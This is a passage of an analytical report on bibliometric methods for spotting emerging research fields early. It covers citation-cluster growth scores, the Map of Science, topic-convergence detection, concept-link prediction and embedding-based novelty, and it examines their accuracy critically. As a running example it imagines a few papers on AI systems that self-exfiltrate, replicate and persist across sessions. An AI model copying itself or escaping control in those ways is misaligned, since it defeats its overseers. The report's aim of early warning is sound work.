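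They defined exceptional growth as a rise of more than 8% a year in a cluster's share of the world's papers. They measured growth from the cluster's highest share so far, so a cluster whose share had fallen had to return to its earlier peak before any growth counted. The 8% threshold comes from business, where analysts have long used revenue growth of 10% to identify promising markets. The world's output of papers grows by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share means roughly 10% growth in papers.

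"Exceptional" is a strong word for this growth, since a cluster at its peak with 30 papers a year would qualify if it had about 40 three years later. The topics that Gracia counted as successes had to triple in the same time.

Klavans and colleagues tested ten possible predictors and kept four:

- **Stage** is 1 ÷ (years since the cluster's peak share + 1). It equals 1 for a cluster that is at its peak now, and a half for one that peaked last year.
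- **Paper vitality** is the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) for the cluster's papers from the past ten years. It is high when most of the papers are very recent.
- **Change in reference vitality** shows whether the cluster's latest papers cite more recent work than its papers did over the previous ten years.
- **Papers in top journals** is the number of papers that the cluster placed that year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.

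The program puts all four on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and combines them:

Score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × papers in top journals

In 2014, the highest-scoring cluster in computing was on software-defined networks, with a score of 3.80. Most of that score came from how young its papers were and from the cluster being at its peak. The cluster's share then grew by 45.9% a year. Eight of the ten highest-scoring clusters in computing, including one on the internet of things, grew exceptionally.

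Across computing, precision was 43% and recall 65% with the older set of clusters, and 48% and 73% with the newer set. The critical success index was therefore about 35% and 41%, well above the 25% benchmark that the researchers had taken from FUSE. In the older set, only 5.3% of computing clusters grew exceptionally, so a cluster flagged by the model was about eight times as likely to do so as one picked at random. Results were worse in some other fields. In a group that included law, economics and political science, precision was 20% and recall 30%. Six of the nine fields met the benchmark.

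As with terms in patents, recent growth accounts for much of this success. A forecaster with only a list of yearly totals could ignore the score and flag every cluster at its peak. The researchers' figures for 2013 imply that this rule would have had a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and an index of 17%. The full score does better than this simple rule.

In the forecasts for 2018, the highest-scoring cluster in computer vision and language was on generative adversarial networks, a way of training one model to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. That cluster already had 964 papers, and the third-ranked cluster, on convolutional neural networks, had 4,238. Anyone following AI in 2018 already knew about both. The list also included "few-shot learning", with only 53 papers, two years before OpenAI used a version of that phrase in the title of its GPT-3 paper. That forecast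 was more useful for early detection, though the topic already had a name.

### What the test leaves out

In each test, Klavans and colleagues used the outcomes to set the number of alarms, allowing about 1.5 for every cluster that later grew exceptionally. Recall is therefore about 1.5 times precision, however good the forecasts are, which is why 43% precision comes with 65% recall, and 48% with 73%. A forecaster working in real time cannot set the number this way, because the outcomes are not yet known. The 2014 test on the older computing clusters had 172 events and about 258 alarms. If only half as many clusters had grown exceptionally, precision with the same number of alarms could not have exceeded 33%.

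Some of the forecasts also used citations made after the date they were forecasting from. A program that builds clusters in 2019 places a 2014 paper partly by which later papers cited it, so it can group a few papers as the start of a topic because the topic has since grown. The computing results of 48% and 73% come from clusters built this way. Klavans and colleagues estimate that new citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to another cluster each year, which suggests a limited effect, but they did not measure the effect on the forecasts.

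The results of 43% and 65% are cleaner, because the researchers built those clusters from papers up to 2012 and then added later papers according to their references. However, they chose the score's weights using cluster growth after 2013 and 2014, and then tested the score on 2014, so the test was not a forecast of unseen events. This probably made little difference, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 observations.

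For dangerous capabilities, a more important limit is that all of these results are for clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When the researchers included smaller clusters, neither set reached an index of 25% in any year. They left small clusters out because one with five papers has to reach only seven to count as growing exceptionally, and because no user they had observed cared about clusters with fewer than about 20 papers. Those users wanted to know where research would have a large impact, but someone worried about a new way to attack computer networks might care a great deal about a cluster of three papers.

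Boyack and Klavans (2022) continued the work with 81 indicators and 20,747 clusters, using 2016 as the forecast year. Further tests on that number of clusters raised accuracy from 32.2 to 39.6, presumably on the same index, by smoothing the indicators over time and choosing the best two for each of 26 fields. Murdick and Klavans say that the largest gains in the 2022 work came from better clusters and not from better indicators. They also report that no FUSE team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements in its lifetime. (BAE Systems' better result was for Chinese patents.)

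### The Map of Science

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has made a version of this forecast public. Its Emerging Technology Observatory runs the Map of Science, a website where anyone can browse clusters of research from around the world and filter for those for which a model predicts exceptional growth.

Rahkovsky and colleagues describe how the centre adapted the method. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and formed 126,915 clusters. Of these, 55,975 had at least 20 papers in the previous 12 months, and the model flagged the 2,000 with the highest scores. In tests on past years, the critical success index averaged 17%, below the 25% benchmark. If the model flagged about as many clusters as later took off, an index of 17% means that about 29% of the flagged clusters took off.

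The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to gaps in the citation links between the four databases. Another possible cause is that they reused the weights from the Scopus study even though one of the four measures had changed. The original formula measured whether a cluster's references had become more recent, while the new one measured how recent the papers citing the cluster were.

The results also depended partly on chance. Clustering algorithms start from a random point, so the researchers repeated their tests with different starting points. For clusters about AI, the index averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because each run grouped the AI papers differently. Whether an AI topic set off an alarm could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

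The forecasts did even worse in use. In 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reported that the model's precision was only about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten of its alarms were false positives.

The Observatory says that fewer than 9% of the clusters in its training data for a new model grew exceptionally. If that rate also applied to the clusters the old model screened, a random selection would have done almost as well as the old model, which had a precision of 10%. That precision could still be useful if exceptional growth were very rare.

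However, the two groups of clusters probably differ. The old model covered only clusters with at least 20 recent papers, and for most of the time it was in use, it relied on a map the centre had built from citations alone. The training data come from a newer map and may include smaller clusters, which reach the threshold more easily. In the Scopus study, 4% to 6% of clusters with at least 20 papers grew exceptionally. Compared with that rate, the old model was about twice as good as chance.

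| Forecasts | Precision | Share of clusters that grew exceptionally |
|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014 | 43% | 5.3% |
| Klavans and colleagues, all nine fields, 2014 | About 35% | 3.8% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, old model in use | About 10% | Under 9%, possibly for a different mix of clusters |

(The first two rows refer to the older set of clusters, and the figures for all nine fields are calculated from the results for each field.)

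The advantage over chance fell from about nine times in the published test to about twice at best. The pandemic may explain some of the fall, since it disrupted publishing while the first forecasts were running. But the fall is large enough that a back-test, however many clusters it covers, is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use.

The Observatory replaced the old model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as past publication counts, the types of document, the number of collaborations between countries and the cluster's age. The developers trained it on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes they already knew. Few clusters grow exceptionally, so the developers repeated the examples of those that did, to prevent the network from scoring well by always predicting no exceptional growth. They held back 20% of the clusters for testing and report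 "huge gains in predictive power" over the old approach.

This test is easier than real forecasting. The developers separated the training data from the test data by cluster, not by year, so the network could learn from some clusters what kinds of research did well after 2022, then answer questions about other clusters in the same year. The Observatory also defined the present clusters in 2025, after every forecast year in the data, which is the situation Klavans and colleagues warned about. The network's forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028, so the first fair test will be possible in 2029.

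The developers acknowledge that the change also made the model's predictions harder to explain. An analyst could see why the old model, which had four predictors, had flagged a cluster. This is much harder with a neural network that uses 141 features, and an analyst who has to persuade somebody to act on an alarm will want a reason. Many alarms also provide little new information. The Observatory's two examples of AI clusters with predicted growth, on robots that combine vision with language and on AI agents in space exploration, were already in the top 1% for recent growth.

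### Where a new subject would go

Even a perfect forecast could cover only existing clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the cluster dataset describes how the centre forms them, and the rules make it very difficult for a new subject to get its own cluster.

When the Observatory rebuilds its clusters, it leaves out young papers because they make the results unstable. A paper can help to form clusters only if it is more than 1,000 days old and has at least one reference and one citation, or if it is more than four years old and has at least ten references. In the earlier example, the three groups' twelve papers on self-copying AI systems are too recent to meet either condition, so they have no influence on the clusters.

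Even if these papers were old enough, there would be too few of them to keep their own cluster. The Observatory dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves each paper to the remaining cluster it has the strongest citation links with. This could separate related papers. Those on self-exfiltration might go to a cluster on network security, those on autonomous replication to one on the evaluation of language models, and those on persistence across sessions to one on software agents.

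Between rebuilds, the Observatory does not create new clusters. It adds new papers roughly every month, each to the existing cluster it cites most. The last rebuild was in 2025, so almost nothing published after the end of 2022 helped to define the present clusters. That excludes nearly all research about ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022.

A forecast also requires at least 20 papers from the past 12 months, so the twelve papers would not qualify even if they had a cluster to themselves. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the map also advises caution about data from the last one or two years, because the databases take time to catch up.

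Defenders of the method can reply that a new subject can be visible before it has its own cluster. Klavans and colleagues argue that clusters seldom form or disappear, and that researchers usually take up new discoveries within existing ones. When a practical way to make graphene appeared in 2004, researchers in several graphite clusters were ready to use it. Others then moved over from work on carbon nanotubes and single crystals, and new clusters on applications such as batteries formed only later. Someone watching the old clusters could have seen the change before graphene had its own.

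This works when the new subject is large compared with the cluster that absorbs it. Twelve papers would add only 4% to a cluster that grows by 300 papers a year, and if they were spread over three such clusters, they would add about 1% to each. The cluster's title and summary would not reveal them either. A language model writes both from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers, which would seldom include any of the new ones. An analyst who already suspected something could find the papers by opening the cluster, but one relying on the map alone would have no reason to open it.

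According to its documentation, the map flags about 5% of its nearly 92,000 clusters, or some 4,600. At the old model's precision, more than 4,100 of these would be false alarms. Checking only the AI clusters reduces the number considerably, but it also misses new abilities that first appear in research on biology or network security.

### Papers that wait for years

Citation methods also miss important papers that are in the database but that nobody cites. Bibliometricians use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a way to measure the delay and applied it to more than 22 million papers.

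Their measure compares a paper's citation history with a straight line from its first year to its best year. For each year, the program takes the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, divides it by the number of citations (or by 1 if there were none), and adds up the results. Suppose a paper receives no citations for ten years, counting the year of publication, and then ten in the next year. The line rises by one citation a year, so the gaps are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the paper scores 45. A paper whose citations rose steadily from zero to ten would score zero.

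Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is not confined to a few unusual papers. Any count of sleeping beauties therefore depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses, so the study measures each paper's delay but does not provide a miss rate for detectors.

One of the most extreme cases of delayed recognition was a 1958 paper by Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide, which became famous only in the 2000s, when the method proved useful for making graphene. A detector that ignored the paper in 1960 would have missed important chemistry, but it is hard to say what an alarm would have achieved, because the work had no such use at the time. The cases that matter for AI would be methods that are usable from the start but overlooked. Delays of decades also seem unlikely in such a fast-moving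 field, but a delay of six months, which would hardly register on this measure, could make a warning useless.

Researchers post preprints without waiting for a journal, which shortens the delay because others can read and cite the work sooner. The Map of Science includes preprints. Comparing texts should also help, because it requires no citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that in December 2025 the map began to combine citation links with a language model's measure of how similar papers' titles and abstracts are. Two papers that use different words for the same ability could now be linked on the day they appear, if the model rates their text as similar.

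The Observatory made this change mainly to produce more coherent clusters, since the old method sometimes grouped unrelated papers because one cited another. It kept the rule about young papers and still places each new paper in the cluster it cites most. Text similarity therefore matters mainly when the Observatory rebuilds the map, by which time a new paper may be several years old. The new clusters also don't match the old ones one-to-one, which makes it harder to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

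Murdick and Klavans put more emphasis on speed. They group papers by bibliographic coupling, use only five years of papers at a time and accept clusters as small as 25 papers. They used to assume that clusters stay fairly stable, but now treat splits and mergers as signs of where new problems are emerging. For instance, a 2018 cluster on editing images with generative adversarial networks had split by 2021 into clusters on filling in missing parts of videos, biometric security and other subjects. In their map of papers from 2020 to 2024, a cluster on medical image segmentation with large general-purpose models consists almost entirely of papers from the last two years. Those papers would have been too recent to form a cluster under the Observatory's age rule.

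This suggests that much of the delay in the Map of Science comes from choices about stability rather than from citations themselves. Murdick and Klavans now forecast citations per paper instead of growth, and their model explains 67% to 73% of the variation between clusters. They consider this good enough to separate high-impact areas from low-impact ones, but not to predict individual breakthroughs. Twelve papers on self-copying AI systems would still be too few to form a cluster, even if they all cited the same earlier work.

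## Watching established topics converge

A new field often forms where researchers from older fields begin to work together. The older fields already have names, so an analyst who watches them may notice the new one before it has a name. The analyst needs only papers that combine familiar subjects in a new way, and does not need a new phrase to count or a cluster of papers that cite one another.

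Several philosophers and sociologists of science have argued that new fields grow out of exchanges between existing ones. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017), in *How Are Topics Born?*, tested this idea on 3 million computer science papers. They compared 75 topics whose names first appeared between 2000 and 2010 with 100 control topics that were well established before 2000. For each new topic, they treated the 20, 40 or 60 topics that most often shared a paper with it as its parents, and checked whether these had drawn together in the five years before the new name appeared. For the control topics, they chose the years of analysis at random.

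### The pace of collaboration

Suppose *a* papers in one year deal with one topic, *b* with another, and *n* with both. The strength of the connection between the topics is the harmonic mean of *n* ÷ *a* and *n* ÷ *b*, which simplifies to 2*n* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If 1,000 papers are about the web, 200 are about knowledge representation and 30 are about both, the strength is 60 ÷ 1,200, or 5%.

The measure uses triangles, meaning three topics that each share papers with the other two. A triangle's strength is the harmonic mean of its three sides, so one weak side lowers it sharply. Sides of 5%, 5% and 1% give a strength of 2.1%, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7%. The slope of a straight line fitted to the triangle's strength in each of the five years shows how fast it is rising. The pace of collaboration is the average slope of all the triangles among a topic's parents, apparently in percentage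 points a year.

On average, the pace was higher for new topics than for the controls, whichever number of parents the researchers used. The pace for "service discovery", which appeared in 2000, was 0.455, compared with 0.156 for that year's controls. The pace for "cloud computing", which appeared in 2006, was 0.241, compared with 0.192. Across the 24 examples in the paper, the pace was between 1.2 and 4 times the control average.

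The statistical evidence is less consistent. Salatino and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.01% of the time. Salatino's dissertation, which describes the same comparison, puts the probability at 4% with 20 parents, 7% with 40 and almost zero with 60. The result with 40 parents is not significant at the usual 5% level.

In the 2004 data, a cut-off of 0.41 identified eight of the nine new topics and none of the nine established ones, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 89% (the paper swaps these two figures). But the researchers chose the cut-off already knowing which topics were new, and it varied by year, from 0.35 in 2001 to 0.23 in 2006. Half the topics in the comparison were new, a far higher base rate than any forecaster would face.

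A forecaster would not know in advance which topics were the parents either. The researchers identified them from papers published after the new topic had appeared, so some may have become linked to it only later. The study is evidence that topics often converge before the new one has a name, but an analyst would still have to work out which topics to watch.

The Semantic Web shows how hard it could be to recognize an emerging topic from these signals. In the years before 2001, the triangle that strengthened fastest linked the World Wide Web, information retrieval and search engines, at 2.5 points a year. The next linked the web, user interfaces and artificial intelligence, at 1.1, and another linked the web, knowledge-based systems and knowledge representation, at 1.0. In hindsight, the last two fit a project to make web pages usable by machines. An analyst in 2000 would probably have read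 the strongest signal as the growth of web search, which it also was.

### How Augur searches for parents

Salatino's system, Augur, looks for converging topics without knowing what they will produce. It works as follows:

1. Augur combines five yearly networks of topics into one. The weight of each link is the slope of the connection's strength over the five years, so a strong but stable partnership counts for little.
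2. It finds every triangle in the network, scores it by the harmonic mean of its three slopes and discards the lowest scores.
3. It connects triangles that share two topics and looks for peaks, which are triangles that score higher than all their neighbours.
4. It gathers the triangles within two steps of each peak into a cluster and keeps the 15 links that are strengthening fastest. Clusters that are more than 70% alike are merged.
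5. It lists the most active authors and most relevant papers for each cluster.

Searching for peaks avoids a problem with a fixed threshold. A low threshold leaves most of computer science in one huge cluster, while a high one removes small areas where collaboration has only begun to grow.

One cluster from the 1998–2002 data contained the World Wide Web, query languages, metadata, search engines and 15 other topics. Salatino counts it as a correct forecast of "semantic search", which appeared in 2003. The list of topics is rather vague, and an analyst might have learned more from the title of the first paper that Augur attached to it, "Managing semantic content for the Web".

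### Augur's results

To test Augur, Salatino listed 1,408 computing topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011. Each came with 25 "ancestors", the older topics it shared the most papers with in its first five years. A cluster counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the ancestors of any topic that appeared in the next two years. Overlap is the number of topics on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Precision is the share of clusters that matched at least one new topic, and recall is the share of new topics that at least one cluster matched.

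The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, for Augur's own clustering method and for four existing algorithms applied to the same networks.

| Last year of data | Augur, 20% overlap | Augur, 10% overlap | Fast Greedy, 10% | Leading Eigenvector, 10% | Fuzzy C-Means, 10% | Clique Percolation, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 64 / 41 | 86 / 76 | 27 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 1 |
| 2000 | 57 / 33 | 78 / 70 | 21 / 7 | 14 / 2 | 96 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
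| 2001 | 63 / 44 | 77 / 72 | 13 / 4 | 11 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 |
| 2002 | 70 / 50 | 82 / 80 | 14 / 4 | 11 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 1 |
| 2003 | 70 / 51 | 83 / 79 | 9 / 2 | 20 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 |
| 2004 | 66 / 42 | 84 / 68 | 11 / 5 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2005 | 56 / 43 | 71 / 66 | 7 / 11 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2006 | 30 / 28 | 43 / 51 | 1 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2007 | 15 / 28 | 28 / 44 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
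| 2008 | 12 / 17 | 15 / 33 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2009 | 3 / 24 | 9 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Salatino considers a 20% overlap enough for a meaningful match, which is a generous threshold. Under it, a cluster matched "Resource Description Framework", a standard for describing data on the web, with six of its 15 topics. The other nine included theorem proving, image analysis and three-dimensional computer graphics.

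The figures also depend on two adjustments. First, Salatino removed clusters in which fewer than 30% of the topics belonged to computer science, since they could not match anything on the list. This cut the number of clusters for 1999 from 238 to 121. Second, Salatino expanded each cluster and each list of ancestors to include the broader subject areas of their topics. For 1999, at a 10% overlap, this raised precision from about 70% to 86% and recall from about 50% to 76%. A cluster can now match a list of ancestors in part because both concern a broad area such as computer security.

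Augur's lead over the other algorithms is less informative than it looks. Clique Percolation put 1,124 of the 2,263 topics in the 2000 network into a single cluster. Even if that cluster contained all 25 ancestors of a new topic, the overlap before the second adjustment would be only about 2%. Very large clusters therefore could not pass the test, whatever they contained. Fuzzy C-Means, the only other algorithm with a high score, reached 96% by chance, because its 24 small clusters all included the same three telecommunications topics, which matched the ancestors of "network coding".

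A better comparison would be with random groups of popular computing topics, about as large as Augur's clusters. Salatino does not report one. Such groups might do quite well, because a cluster from 2002 could match any of 353 new topics, each with 25 ancestors, and subjects such as the web and information retrieval were ancestors of many of those topics.

A single cluster can also match many topics. One cluster from the 2004 data contained ten security topics, including cryptography, authentication and network protocols. It matched more than 40 of the 375 topics that appeared in the next two years, so this one alarm could have added more than ten percentage points to recall. Because of such matches, precision and recall cannot be combined into a critical success index, and Augur's results are not comparable with those for citation clusters.

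Some of the forecasts came after the topic already had a name. Salatino dated each topic from the year its name had appeared on five papers, to exclude stray uses. "Deep learning" first appears in the data in 2003 but counts as new in 2005, so a cluster from the 2004 data could have received credit for forecasting it a year after the term first appeared.

Results fell sharply after 2005, which Salatino attributes mainly to missing data. The list has 241 new topics for 2005 but only five for 2011, although the number of papers kept rising. The 146 clusters from 2009 could be matched against only 17 new topics. In Augur's defence, Salatino found that 72% of unmatched clusters kept developing the following year, with stronger or additional links. The share was 79% for matched clusters, however, so continued development does little to distinguish correct detections from false ones.

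Salatino found that 241 of the 1,408 topics matched no cluster. Their ancestors looked reasonable; those of "wearable devices", for instance, included mobile computing, sensors and patient monitoring. But the average pace of collaboration among the ancestors was only 0.02, compared with 0.29 for matched topics. For more than half of the unmatched topics it was negative, meaning that they appeared while collaboration among their supposed ancestors was declining. Salatino suggests that some topics arise abruptly, from new technologies or discoveries.

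### Forecasting links between concepts

A more specific forecast would name two concepts that nobody has studied together and predict that somebody soon will. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes Science4Cast, a 2021 competition on this task. It used a network of 64,719 concepts extracted from 143,000 papers on AI, in which two concepts were linked if they occurred in the same title or abstract. Competitors received the network as it stood some years earlier and ranked 10 million unconnected pairs by how likely they were to become linked.

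The best methods achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of up to 93%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of concepts that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing scores 50%. For pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers, the best score was over 99.5%. The strongest entries relied on hand-designed features, such as how many neighbours each concept had and how many the two shared.

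These AUC scores are less impressive than they look. The network's most connected concepts include "neural network", "real world" and "experimental result", and a method can rank many pairs correctly by predicting that well-connected concepts will gain more new links. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so the scores give little indication of how many alarms would be false.

In the Science4Cast data, 1–3% of the pairs became linked, but new links can be far rarer in practice. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts on 2 million randomly chosen pairs of concepts, of which 307 became linked within three years. A model that caught 90% of those links and wrongly flagged 10% of the other pairs would normally have an AUC of 90% or more. Yet it would raise about 276 correct alarms and 200,000 false ones, a precision of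 0.14%. The study's simplest model scored 91% on the Science4Cast data, which would have placed it second in the competition.

An analyst who reads only the top of the list does much better. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) reports that 72 of its 100 highest-ranked pairs became linked within two years, compared with 1.75% of all pairs. Some of those may have been old combinations under new names. A stricter test excluded pairs that earlier papers had mentioned together under any variant of their names. The success rate in that test was 36% for forecasts from the end of 2015 and 50% for those from the end of 2019. These rates are still impressive, but the pairs a model ranks highest are likely to be ones that specialists would also expect.

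Other researchers have changed the measure or the target. *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (2026) uses a score based on precision and recall, which penalises false alarms when links are rare, and improves on the best earlier method by 71%. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) uses 21 million papers to predict which new pairs will attract many citations, which helps separate important links from trivial ones.

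Most of these forecasts need a name for each concept. *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022) explains that new links in Science4Cast form only between concepts already in the network. The organisers also took their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it could include terms coined after the date of the forecast. In *Bridging Concepts*, Shin and Whang (2026) use language models to forecast links for concepts absent from the training data, but a paper must still mention a concept before a model can extract it.

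### How much vocabulary the approach still needs

Augur doesn't need a name for the new topic, but it does need names for the parent topics. These come from an ontology, a structured list of about 16,000 computing topics and their relationships. A program generated the list from 35,983 keywords and discarded more than half, including some that appeared in too few papers. According to *Ontology Extraction and Usage in the Scholarly Knowledge Domain* (2020), using the ontology raised Augur's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, by more than 30%. The approach therefore works best in fields whose vocabulary is already well organized. AI researchers change their terms quickly, so a parent topic may itself be too new to be on the list.

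The analyst receives an area to investigate. The 2004 security cluster matched both "phishing", a way to trick people into revealing passwords, and "homomorphic encryption", which protects data while a computer processes it. An analyst would have had to read the papers to tell the attack from the defence, because the ten topic names did not distinguish them.

Whether a few papers can trigger an alert depends on the size of the parent topics. Suppose the twelve papers on self-copying AI systems all appear in one year and all combine network security with language models, two topics not previously linked. If each topic has 5,000 papers a year, the strength of their connection rises from zero to 24 ÷ 10,000, or 0.24%. The slope over five years is about 0.05 percentage points a year, below the average for the established topics in the 2017 study. If each topic has only 200 papers a year, the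 slope is 1.2 percentage points a year, which would stand out. Narrow parent topics allow detection long before a term count or a citation cluster would show a change, if the ontology includes those topics.

Some capabilities may emerge without bringing separate fields together. Deep learning is one of Salatino's successful examples, but the topics that converged before it, such as classification, pattern recognition and feature extraction, were closely related areas within machine learning. A capability that comes from scaling alone could produce even less convergence, because the paper describing the larger model may have the same keywords as the one before it.

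Convergence is a more promising sign when the danger comes from combining fields, as when researchers apply language models to the design of viruses. Augur is poorly suited to detecting such combinations, because its filter removes clusters made up mostly of topics outside computer science. Link prediction has a similar gap. *FOS* (2025), which introduces a test for links between disciplines, notes that existing datasets often cover only one field.

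## Comparing meaning with embeddings and language models

Term counts depend on a common phrase, citation clusters on a common reference, and convergence detectors on a recognised parent field. New work may lack any of these, but it always has a text, and software can compare texts by what they describe. The first abstract on "self-exfiltration" and the first on "autonomous replication" would both describe an AI system that copies itself to another computer. A program that detects this similarity can connect the two papers as soon as both are published.

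### Turning a text into numbers

The usual tool for comparing the meaning of texts is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. Developers train the network on pairs of related texts, such as a paper and one it cites, until related texts get similar lists. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) uses SPECTER2, a network for scientific papers that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers. The individual numbers mean little to a human reader, but the closeness of two lists indicates how related the texts are.

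The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, it is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the paper on self-exfiltration came out as (3, 4, 0), the one on autonomous replication as (4, 3, 0) and one on film recommendations as (0, 3, 4). Each list has a length of 5. The first two papers have a similarity of (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25, or 0.96, while the first and third have a similarity of (0 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25, or 0.48. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so here the distances are 0.04 and 0.52.

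Embeddings cope with rewording better than word matching does. According to *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), the overlap in word sequences between a passage and its paraphrase falls to zero as the passage gets longer, so a program that compares words would treat the paraphrase as new. Embeddings still capture the shared meaning. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) measured this by having a language model reword 300 solutions to mathematics problems while keeping every step. The reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. The gap is clear but not huge, and a reworded text is easier to match with its original than two groups' independent descriptions of similar findings are to match with each other.

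Embeddings also help with words with several meanings, which *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) identifies as a source of bias in keyword methods. "Replication" can mean that a program copies itself or that a scientist repeats an experiment, and the surrounding words usually show which is meant.

Matching words or embeddings may miss an idea that researchers have renamed over several years. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expected this problem when they built the test of early signals in AI research described in *BackTrend*, so they traced each idea into 2024 by counting papers that cited its early papers. This risk is a reason to combine text with citations, as the Map of Science now does.

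### Distance from earlier work

The simplest detector built on embeddings measures how far a new paper lies from earlier ones. The 2026 study of information systems journals compares each article with its 10 nearest neighbours from the previous two years and treats a large average distance as a sign of novelty. Distances shrink as the literature grows, because a larger collection is more likely to contain something similar, so the study ranks each article only against others from the same year. As a result, the ranking can't show whether the articles of 2025 were more unusual overall than those of other years.

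Fields also differ in how crowded they are. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, deal with this by comparing a paper with its own neighbourhood, in a database of 28 million papers:

1. The program finds the 50 papers nearest to the new one and averages their cosine distances from it.
2. It does the same for each of the new paper's 100 nearest neighbours.
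3. The novelty score is the percentage of those neighbours whose average distance is no greater than the new paper's.

A paper scores 90 if its average distance is 0.30 and 90 of its 100 neighbours have an average of 0.30 or less. A score means roughly the same thing in a crowded field as in a sparse one.

In tests, the method had an AUC of 82% for machine learning papers and 76.5% for medical ones. With the two fields mixed, it reached 79.5%, compared with 59.7% for the best alternative. But the "novel" papers in the test all dated from 2024 and 2025, while the others were older, heavily cited papers, so ranking them by publication date alone would have given an AUC of 100%. Heavily cited papers also have crowded neighbourhoods because many researchers followed them, and some were probably very novel when they came out. The test therefore shows that the score can be used to identify a crowded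 area, which is easier than finding the one new idea among this month's papers.

A better check is to ask researchers how novel their own papers were. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto, 2021) counts a paper as novel if the works it cites are far apart in meaning. A *Correction* (2026) to its results table gives correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 between the best versions of this measure and researchers' overall ratings of their own papers' novelty, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. For new methods, the correlation was only 0.04, which is discouraging for a field like AI, where so many papers present a new method.

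Few novelty measures have been tested even this much. *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding* says that most earlier measures were never validated. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) concludes that peer review is the only generally recognised method that works across disciplines.

Counting new phrases can still work well. In *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026), measures based on new noun phrases were particularly good at separating Nobel Prize-winning papers from other high-quality work, because the winning papers often introduced new terms. However, counts of new word combinations failed to pick out the papers that expert reviewers at F1000Prime, a recommendation service, had marked as novel. Embeddings are most useful for discoveries that don't come with a new term, which are harder to detect by counting terms.

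### How BERTrend finds growing groups

One distant paper may just be strange. Several distant papers that lie close together are better evidence of a new topic, especially if more keep arriving. Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean (2024), in *BERTrend*, built a detector on this principle and released its code. It works as follows:

1. **Slicing.** BERTrend divides the documents into short periods, such as a week for preprints or two days for news. It splits long documents into paragraphs and discards fragments of fewer than 100 characters.
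2. **Embedding.** A ready-made language network turns each text into a list of numbers, which a second program compresses to five.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups within each period. It decides for itself how many there are, and a group can be as small as two texts. The most distinctive words in a group become its label.
4. **Merging.** BERTrend compares each new group with the topics from earlier periods. If the closest has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the group joins it. Otherwise the group becomes a new topic. A topic keeps its first embedding permanently, so that it can't gradually drift into a different subject.
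5. **Popularity.** A topic's popularity rises by one for each new document. In a period with no new documents, BERTrend multiplies it by e^(−λΔt²), where Δt is the number of days since the last addition and λ is a setting such as 0.01.
6. **Sorting.** BERTrend collects all the popularity values from a recent window of time. Topics below the 10th percentile are noise and those above the median are strong signals. Topics in between are weak signals if their popularity is rising and noise if it is falling.

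Boutaleb and colleagues ran BERTrend on 367,248 abstracts of computer science preprints from 2017 to 2023 and 184,811 *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2023. They evaluated it qualitatively, by looking at how it had classified topics whose later history they knew. They did not measure false positives or misses, because there was no agreed list of real weak signals to check against.

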